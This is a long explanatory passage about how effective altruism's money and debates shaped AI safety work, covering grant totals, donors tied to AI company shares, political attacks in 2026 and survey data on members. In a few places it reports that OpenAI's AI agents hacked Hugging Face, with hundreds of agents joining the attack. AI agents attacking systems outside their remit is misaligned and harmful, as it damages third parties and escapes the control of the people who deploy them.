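Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and the future would achieve only 10% of the value it could have. Multiplying these gives 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The comparison depends on the 10% figure, which people will dispute if they disagree about what makes a society good. It also leaves out tractability. Governments have some idea how to reduce the risk of a pandemic but much less idea how to produce a nearly ideal civilisation.

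MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that AI companies have no vision of how people would live among trillions of AI beings, and admitted he had "no clue" himself. He discusses narrower questions that people might make progress on sooner in the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025), such as what character companies should give their models and who should govern space.

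### An independent podcast and funded journalists

Dwarkesh Patel reaches many of the same listeners without working for an effective altruist organisation. He sells advertising on his podcast and interviews researchers and executives for hours at a time, often after weeks of preparation. Kokotajlo and Alexander launched "AI 2027" on the show in April 2025. The podcast gave the network's arguments a large audience, but Patel has also given long interviews to people who disagree with Kokotajlo and Alexander. One was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Patel himself argued that year that models would not replace most office workers until they could learn on the job as people do.

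The network has more direct ties to some newsrooms. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career journalists to cover AI at established news organisations. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The centre also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

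Critics in the AI industry object that donors who fear an AI catastrophe are paying for news coverage of that risk. Tarbell replies that donors have no say over stories, and that editors at the host newsrooms, who are independent of the centre, assign and check the fellows' work.

The reply deals with direct interference, but donors can influence coverage without reading a draft. If a programme attracts reporters who already find AI risk important, newspapers will run more stories about it, even if each story is accurate. A study could test for this by comparing the subjects and sources of fellows' articles with those of their desk colleagues' articles. Many publishers also have licensing deals with AI companies, and that money might affect how a newsroom covers AI too. Readers can judge both financial ties more easily if editors disclose them next to the article.

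There is some evidence that money from the network doesn't buy agreement. Asterisk, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, published Collier's harsh review of the field's best-known book. But Collier disputed how well Yudkowsky and Soares had argued their case, and a funder worried about AI could welcome that criticism. People also move between journalism and grantmaking. Dylan Matthews, who helped start Vox's Future Perfect, joined Coefficient Giving in 2025 to work on economic growth. His move shows that a reporter on this subject may later want a job from one of the field's main donors, but it doesn't cast doubt on the articles he had already written.

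### Should AI dominate effective altruism?

The success of AI safety created a problem for effective altruism, which had funded it. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (October 2025) described two common reactions. Some people, especially in AI safety, regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that could fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health, farm animals and effective giving.

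MacAskill proposed that the movement should take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. He kept the existing causes and added about ten, including the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI persuasion, coups and the governance of space. He also suggested rough shares:

| Activity | Suggested share |
|---|---|
| Introductory courses | At least 30% on causes outside AI safety, biological risks, animals and global health |
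| Public debate online | About 50% on the transition to a world with AGI |
| People's main work | About 15% on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more |

MacAskill's argument is mostly about neglectedness. Fellowships such as MATS already train technical safety researchers, and some companies might pay a new one around $1 million a year, including shares. Hardly anybody is paid to study the rights of AIs, so an extra person working on them may achieve more. He acknowledges that these fields have few organisations to join, and compares them to work on AI takeover around 2014. He also admits that the argument looks weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because then almost nothing else matters. A field can also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress in it, which would count against it under the three-factor method.

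He was equally critical of how the movement presented itself. He thought that after FTX collapsed, its leaders had asked what would protect their brand instead of what was true and important, and that this had made online debate lifeless without making them popular. He argued that they would be controversial anyway, so they should say what they believed. Readers gave the post 477 points, a high score for the Forum, so regular users valued it, though they may not have accepted his percentages.

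Supporters of the older causes worried that people who concentrate on one way of doing good may forget to ask whether it is still the best. Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, agreed that there were "some concerning signs" of this, though she had also met people in AI safety who questioned their field's assumptions. She wanted more research comparing causes, which the movement's method requires. But 80,000 Hours, which had popularised that method, was now planning little work outside AI.

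Open Philanthropy was meanwhile trying to appeal to donors with many different interests, and on 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it wanted to advise more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and opened its programmes as funds that others could join. A coefficient multiplies the quantity next to it, and the name also contains "co" and "efficient". The organisation also changed its name because some journalists had thought its staff worked for OpenAI, and some applicants had confused it with George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

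According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), "Open" had also referred to a level of transparency the organisation no longer practised, which had included publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Each fund now displays its own selection of grants instead of sharing one central database. That may suit donors choosing a cause, but it makes it harder for outsiders to trace the network's money.

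Neither announcement mentions effective altruism. The stated reasons are enough to explain the change of name, although critics could see it as an attempt to escape an unpopular label. The organisation did have new donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still provided most of the rest, so the movement continued to depend on one couple.

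By late 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was telling the press that the movement covered more than AI safety. Zachary Robinson, its head and one of Anthropic's first trustees, told AFP that AI safety was getting the most emphasis, but "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He added that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

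Robinson had a reason to stress malaria while politicians were attacking the movement over AI, but the known spending is consistent with his claim. Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, about 15% of its total, though that figure excludes AI policy and training. It also renewed its support for GiveWell, which had not expected the money to continue past 2025. But a student who came to the movement in 2026 through 80,000 Hours, its new videos or a campus group would hear mainly about AI, even though much of the money was still going to other causes.

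## Since 2023: larger grants and political attacks

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much money to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme reports these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
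| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

The billion-dollar figure is a forecast, but it is plausible because Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research. That is nearly three times the 2019 grant that started CSET. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four years. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation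 about it.

A lower figure for 2025, $157 million, covers only technical safety research, while the $351 million also includes security and field-building. Some people get lower totals by adding up the grants on Coefficient Giving's website, which doesn't list all of them. A commitment can cover several years, so a group's annual spending may be much smaller than its grant.

Coefficient Giving is hurrying mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, and because the head of the programme does too, citing AI agents that write software and AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Revenue is weak evidence for such a forecast, because a product can sell well without being close to doing a scientist's job. But the programme's staff think most of their grants would be worth making even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

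They also expect many new donors, and want to have organisations ready to use the money. Groups need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today may achieve more than a dollar in two years. Expanding early is risky if the donors don't turn up, because a group that grows from 20 staff to 80 will need roughly four times its old budget every year and may have only one funder to ask.

### Other funders and the expected wave of donations

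The table gives rough estimates for the other large funders, based on their announcements and published grants. Some money may appear twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
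| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 57% in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's share depends partly on what counts as AI safety spending, since its programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

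Berger expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund.

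Charities have received very little of this so far. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Shortly before the offering, Mint's *New AI millionaires want wealth advisers* reported that AI founders had made only a handful of major gifts. Advisers often suggest donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose a charity later. Money can therefore count as donated for years before any charity receives it.

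More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, according to Spear's' *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, which cites the Financial Times. This is good evidence that some staff intend to give, but Anthropic has thousands of employees, and the pledge doesn't require anyone to give to AI safety. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay inspired the first members of Giving What We Can, told KSL that the new money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

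### Why there are too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its work. About 70 people work on its AI grants, so on average each would have to award more than $14 million in 2026. Grantmakers have to judge whether a research plan makes sense and whether the applicants can carry it out, and they may also have to find a founder for a project they think is necessary but nobody has proposed. 80,000 Hours recommends this career in *Grantmaking for AI safety* because so few people have the skills, and discloses that grants largely pay for its own work too.

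Coefficient Giving has a billion dollars but can't hire enough people, because new recruits need experienced managers, who are also scarce. Critics say it could give more to groups it already trusts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund manages with temporary reviewers, who spend a month or two deciding which applicants to support. Coefficient Giving's staff answer that starting organisations takes far more time than responding to applications. The staff shortage therefore better explains why some projects don't exist than why an established group lacks money.

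Coefficient Giving has also sped up its approvals. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This leaves fewer people to notice a conflict of interest or a bad plan, and mistakes cost more when grants are larger. A slower process doesn't always prevent mistakes either. Many people in the movement now regret the 2017 grant to OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy's staff explained at length.

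### When donors' fortunes depend on AI companies

OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving is one of Redwood's main funders. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", because the next wave of money for such groups will come from those companies' shareholders.

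If the shares fall, the donations will fall too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted said that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10%, but that he himself would have guessed higher. An 80% fall would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money is supposed to be an alternative, also have much of their wealth in AI.

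Another person told Chen that this might not matter much, since AI safety would need less money if the companies crashed. This is reasonable if they crash because AI has stopped improving. But shares could also collapse because a government shut down one company in favour of another, or because competition wiped out profits while the technology kept advancing. Safety groups would then lose their funding even though the danger had not decreased.

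Donors can also affect researchers' independence while their shares are rising. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement, published the day before Anthropic's offering, that accuses the company of racing towards superintelligence while cultivating a responsible image. More than 1,000 people have signed it. The Center's *AISN #86* adds that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", and that researchers therefore hesitate to criticise them.

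In 2026 most of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna and from the other donors in the table, so Anthropic's leaders were clearly not the sole funders. (Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic but does not run it.) The worry about the future is better founded, since researchers may soon be asking Anthropic's founders for grants. The Center for AI Safety has attacked Anthropic in public despite past funding from Open Philanthropy, but a small group with only one funder would find that harder.

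Malaria charities now share some of this exposure. On 23 July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. At GiveWell's average cost of about $5,500 per life saved, $1 billion would save around 180,000 lives. The true number will probably be lower, because GiveWell has had to accept less cost-effective programmes. Its minimum has fallen from eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark to six.

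Coefficient Giving warned that the increase might not last, since much of the money it expects depends on very volatile assets. In October it also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce the number of nets the foundation can buy.

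### How effective altruism became a political target

The network's money attracted political attention well before 2026. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which used the money to pay fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Such arrangements are legal and common in Washington, where scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s. But Open Philanthropy also funded groups that wanted stricter rules on AI, so it was fair to ask whether lawmakers knew who paid the people advising them.

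David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Trump's AI czar, complains more broadly that organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tough regulation and could cause the United States to lose its lead (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The phrase suggests that these organisations share a purpose and a financial interest, but it leaves open whether the regulation would reduce the risk.

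In February 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove two restrictions on its model Claude. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that could operate without human intervention. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accusing the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. But someone could support both restrictions on civil-liberties grounds without accepting effective altruism.

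The attacks became much more frequent after a summer of calls to slow AI down:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduces the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduces an amended FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | Some 1,300 employees of the leading American laboratories ask the government to slow the automation of AI development |
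| 26 August | METR and Redwood publish their investigation of the attack |
| 9 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI companies are risking people's lives |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 14–16 September | Trump calls fears about AI a hoax, and the Pentagon attacks effective altruism on X |
| By 24 September | A memo attacking the movement circulates in the White House |

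*Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump told Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 16 September an account linked to the Pentagon added a picture of Trump and the promise that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

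AFP calls the document that followed "a White House memo", but Curi and Caputo report that its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House. He wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He also brought up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Amodei. Singer says the memo's title presents it as opposition research, material campaigns collect to damage an opponent.

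The line about foreigners misstates the movement's principle. Effective altruists count foreigners and citizens equally, and they give abroad because their money saves more lives there. There is still a real disagreement here, because someone who thinks people owe more to their fellow citizens can object to counting everyone equally. The line about shrimp is more misleading. Some members do care about shrimp, but the movement has spent far more on fighting malaria, which mostly kills young children.

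Forlini says the administration fears that regulation would help China overtake the United States and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. She also suggests that the administration's allies attack the movement to discredit a wider public fear before Congress acts on it. The movement is a convenient target because its members lean left and some of its causes, such as concern for shrimp, sound strange. Mocking those causes is easier than explaining why an AI company's agents hacked another company.

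Opponents of Trump have attacked the movement too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. The Anthropic founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is hard to reconcile with hoarding, but seven people would choose where $112 billion goes, which fits the complaint about oligarchy better.

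### Was there a coordinated campaign?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel helped found, makes the most detailed case that effective altruists planned the summer's events. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown, and traces the people behind the employees' letter, the investigation and Coxon's resignation to the same donors, employers and friends.

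Parts of the account are persuasive. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA Global conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. So people with ties to the network did help with the letter, which isn't surprising, since collecting 1,300 signatures across rival companies takes coordination. The letter's organisers disclosed the two groups' support.

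Coxon's resignation is better evidence of private planning. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his departure on X. His account had no followers, yet three other users reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who led "AI 2027", and Encode's general counsel. They probably knew the announcement was coming. But someone who resigns to warn the public will usually want publicity, and may reasonably ask campaigners for help.

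The timing doesn't show that Coxon's announcement was connected to METR's report two weeks earlier or Amodei's essay three days later. Coxon also accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", an odd message for a campaign meant to benefit Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged by 19 November to donate his Anthropic shares. The pledge makes a financial motive less likely, but it doesn't show who helped him.

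The links between the investigators and effective altruism are weaker evidence. METR's founder started a student effective altruism society, and co-author Ajeya Cotra used to work at Coefficient Giving. But OpenAI chose METR and Redwood, and few other groups had the skills to study hundreds of AI agents acting together. To use invented numbers, if a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret plan, and nine in ten qualified teams have ties to effective altruism, learning that the investigators have such ties should raise her estimate only to about 22%. She would expect to find those ties either way.

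The investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The Stanford Review, which accuses them of exploiting the incident, gives a more alarming account than they do, saying that more than 1,200 agents "colluded".

The Stanford Review also points out that Lieu and Obernolte had both accepted donations from Anthropic. The donations may have made them more willing to listen to the company. But both congressmen have computing degrees and were interested in AI long before the donations, so Anthropic may have donated because of that interest. Obernolte's bill was an amended version, so work on it had begun earlier. Anthropic is also the main funder of Public First, an advocacy group that pays for most of a political action committee's work. This is lobbying by a company with a commercial interest in the rules, and critics can object to it for that reason, regardless of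 any connection to effective altruism.

Other links in the map are wrong or misleading. The Stanford Review says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but Max Tegmark is its president. The newspaper connects Hedley to Bankman-Fried because Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund closed in 2022 and Hedley joined Longview in 2024. It connects another Guidelight leader, Steven Adler, to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Thiel once funded the Singularity Institute's conference, so the same method would place The Stanford Review in the network.

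Groups that share a funder don't necessarily share a message either. The newspaper lists the Forecasting Research Institute among Hedley's connections because Coefficient Giving supplies most of its budget. But the experts the institute surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, a forecast unlikely to help a funder that wanted to create panic.

Many Americans also wanted a slowdown before the supposed campaign began. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack, in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. Publicity did make the subject more prominent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

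Mowshowitz argues against the related theory that AI companies spread fear to attract customers or to get favorable rules. If they wanted their staff to frighten people, he argues, they would not discourage them from talking about the danger, and employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. This is evidence against a campaign run by the companies, but weaker evidence against one run by outside campaigners. A chief executive might also prefer to deliver the warning himself. In early December, Amodei published a sequel to his essay with a five-part outline for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*.

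By the autumn, people with no obvious connection to effective altruism were also taking action. The Center for AI Safety reports that on 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleging that the companies were endangering the public. One of the groups was Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971.

The record therefore shows that campaigners who knew one another and often shared funders took advantage of an event they had not caused. Proving premeditation would take more evidence, such as messages from before July that set out the sequence, or a grant conditional on a group publishing at a particular time. The Stanford Review produced neither. It concedes that a slowdown could reduce existential risk, and whether a slowdown would do so doesn't depend on who asked for it.

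### The Economist's criticism

In an editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times, The Economist said that attacks on effective altruists as undemocratic and cultish were "too crude". It praised the movement's charitable roots and its record of predicting rapid progress in AI, and noted that many recent safety incidents resembled scenarios effective altruists had described on their blogs years earlier. It objected mainly to the way they reason.

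The editorial's examples include the view that trillions of people with lives barely worth living would be better than billions with good lives. A theory that adds up everyone's well-being can imply this, because two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a higher total (two trillion) than ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each (one trillion). Derek Parfit called this view the repugnant conclusion in 1984, and philosophers have tried to avoid it since. Many of them reject it, and effective altruists don't have to accept it.

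The Economist proposed that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake. This is a good reason for caution, particularly when a long calculation recommends something cruel. But people have sometimes been wrong about what is intolerable. Many slaveholders, for example, thought it outrageous to count enslaved people as their equals. The rule also can't settle how much to spend on AI safety, because it doesn't identify the mistake in an argument and most people don't find such spending intolerable.

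The editorial's complaint about uncertainty applies more directly to the movement's spending. Nobody can reliably weigh the interests of the billions of people alive now, let alone everyone who might live later. In a crude calculation, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh every present concern. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI safety varied by a factor of ten billion depending on how many future people they assumed. Even a donor who ignores future people has to guess how much a grant reduces the danger.

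The Economist also warned that someone who calculates on behalf of billions of people may lose sight of individuals and start to act like a central planner. It mentioned the French revolutionaries and Lenin, though it admitted that effective altruists were "hardly about to bring back the guillotine". The comparison is weak, since MacAskill and Pummer's definition forbids breaking moral constraints and the movement has mostly worked by giving money away. The warning about planners fits better in a field where a few grantmakers supply over half of the money and a few trustees can appoint most of a leading AI company's directors.

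### Replies from Singer and Robinson

Singer, who was answering the administration rather than The Economist, pointed to the movement's record in charity. GiveWell estimates that the more than $2.6 billion in donations it has directed will save over 340,000 lives. This is a strong reply to anyone who says the movement cares only about shrimp or machines. But the administration was attacking the movement's influence on AI policy, and saving children from malaria doesn't show that its advice about AI is right.

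Singer says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often criticised other effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. He now thinks that controlling AI is an urgent problem even for people who care only about the near future, because AI could do enormous harm without killing everyone. He is more credible on this point than someone who has spent a career warning about extinction. He also fears that Trump will turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as Singer believes happened with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible.

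Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, and that the movement could explain them better. He thought it was growing again after several hard years following the collapse of FTX, and pointed to attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in October. Better explanations could correct the claim that effective altruists value foreigners above citizens, but they won't persuade people who understand the principle of counting everyone equally and reject it.

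Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about the same as it is giving through GiveWell. Robinson's claim that global health has received much more money than AI for many years therefore needs updating. Global health may still receive more once Coefficient's other health grants and everyone else's donations are included, but the gap has narrowed greatly.

Neither man answered The Economist's worry about power. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that it was good for effective altruism to have no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Having no leader makes it harder for anyone to give the movement orders, but it doesn't make the funding less concentrated, and neither the movement's members nor the public can vote out a grantmaker.

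## What studies show about the network's members and influence

Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, runs the EA Survey, an online questionnaire for anyone who identifies with the movement. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents.

| | Respondents in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% |
| Women | 26.3% |
| Non-binary or another description | 4.9% |
| White | 75% |
| Asian | 10.3% |
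| Median age | 31 |
| Students | 23.3% |
| Left or centre-left | 70% |
| Centre | 11.9% |
| Libertarian | 7.3% |
| Right or centre-right | 4.5% |
| Vegan or vegetarian | 45.8% |

The median age of respondents was 25 in 2014. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, which fits reports that AI safety groups are displacing effective altruism groups on campuses. But the share would also fall if earlier members graduated and stayed. Women make up a larger share of recent joiners than of early ones. Either the movement now recruits a larger share of women, or women leave sooner than men.

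The share of respondents on the left, as opposed to the centre-left, fell between 2022 and 2024. Changes of opinion explain this better than departures do. After one reader of the results suggested that many left-wing members had quit because of the movement's scandals, the researchers used email addresses to trace people across the two surveys. They could not find 77% of the left-wing respondents from 2022 in the 2024 data, but the figures were similar for the centre-left (73%) and the centre (74%). Among left-wing respondents who were traced, 27% called themselves centre-left in 2024. Some of those who could not be found may have taken the survey again without giving an email address.

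Nobody knows how well the survey respondents represent the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that many people don't respond, that membership fluctuates, and that the researchers have no complete count of members to compare their sample with. The researchers also suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond. The number of respondents fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, so changes between surveys may partly reflect who responded.

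### How support for AI risk has changed

In 2014, EA Survey respondents could only say whether they supported a cause. Since 2015 they have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Global poverty was clearly ahead in 2015 and still had the highest average rating in 2020. *EA Survey 2024*, by Pedersen and Moss, reports that AI risk had caught up by 2024, with about 70% of respondents calling each of the two causes a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, and animal welfare, which had also risen, for 21%.

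Pedersen and Moss also asked how the movement should divide its resources. They counted people as highly engaged if they described their engagement as high or considerable.

| Share of resources for | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | about 35% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | about 37% | 29.6% | 45.8% |

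The near-tie in the first column therefore depends on who answers the survey. If the movement actually has three less engaged members for every highly engaged one, the same opinions would produce shares of about 42% for near-term causes that help people and 32% for longtermist causes. In a separate survey, active members from more than ten cause areas rated AI risk as less promising than global health and animal welfare.

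Members are also divided about longtermism. Pedersen and Moss asked members whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but responses formed two clusters, one in favour and one against. People who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher. A reader asked why AI should count as a longtermist cause when many members expect the danger within ten years. One of the researchers replied that people who gave AI high ratings assigned almost twice as much money to longtermist causes. This doesn't fully answer the question, because someone worried only about people alive today could also have chosen that category, which included global catastrophic risks.

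Highly engaged members may favour AI as a cause because the movement changed their minds. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future.

But the average could also move because people leave. In the 2019 survey, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement. If 60 of 100 members prioritised poverty and 40 prioritised AI, and 20 of the poverty group left, AI's share would rise from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Many respondents in 2019 had switched causes, but the survey can't show how much of the trend this switching explains, because most people who have left don't answer.

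This problem also affects what the surveys can show about the collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX. Soon after the collapse, Rethink Priorities found that most respondents still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. When Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed members again in December 2023 and January 2024, satisfaction with the community had declined. The true fall may be larger, since the most disillusioned people had the least reason to reply. But some of the decline may be due to other events in those 14 months. Bostrom had apologised for his old email, and OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman and then taken him back.

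### What brought people into longtermist work

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a survey to find out which of its community-building grants had worked. The respondents worked, or wanted to work, on AI risk, biosecurity or other longtermist priorities. Rose summarises their answers in *Introduction & Takeaways*.

The funder's staff chose the respondents by asking advisers to name people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a guide, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being barred from the field. Rose reports that 217 of the 242 people invited took part, a very high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Each received $200 or directed it to a charity. Staff and advisers then confidentially weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, so some people's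 answers counted much more than others' in many of the results.

Respondents divided the credit for their impact roughly as follows. The second column comes from a question about only the few largest influences.

| Influence | Leaving out personal contact | Including personal contact |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Conversations with particular people | – | 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other writing | 20–30% | 15% |
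| Local groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | 10% |

The most consistently influential organisations were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, along with local and university groups. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, did as well on some measures but worse on others. The most consistently influential writers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. Singer's best-known argument is about helping poor people who are alive now, so his place on the list suggests that some respondents came because of global poverty and later moved to AI, as the 2019 switchers did.

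The influence of student groups was very concentrated. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of all the credit that went to groups. Respondents first heard of the movement's ideas at an average age of 20, and 9% had heard of them by 16.

About half as many respondents discovered effective altruism through MacAskill's podcast interviews as through his book *Doing Good Better*, though the numbers were very small. Podcasts may matter more later, when people who already know the ideas are choosing a job.

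Open Philanthropy might have received different answers from a broader group. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, members most often named personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups as contributing to their ability to do good. GiveWell is not among the top answers on Open Philanthropy's list.

Rose had thought it plausible that a few projects would be over 100 times as influential as the rest, but the differences were much smaller. This is useful evidence for a grantmaker deciding whether to back several kinds of project, but weaker evidence about any one organisation. Some of the advisers who picked respondents worked at organisations in the survey, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on its design. Open Philanthropy also chose not to publish full rankings.

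Rose also warns that the data consist mainly of success stories. If a student group inspires five people and puts off ten, only the five are invited to take the survey, where they can credit the group. Groups and writing associated with the rationalist community drew more negative answers than others did, even from people who had stayed.

### How the community produces knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the network from outside. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, use the sociological idea of an epistemic culture, the practices by which a group decides what it knows. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one community, and they trace how its ideas develop and spread through four channels:

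- careers advice and online forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

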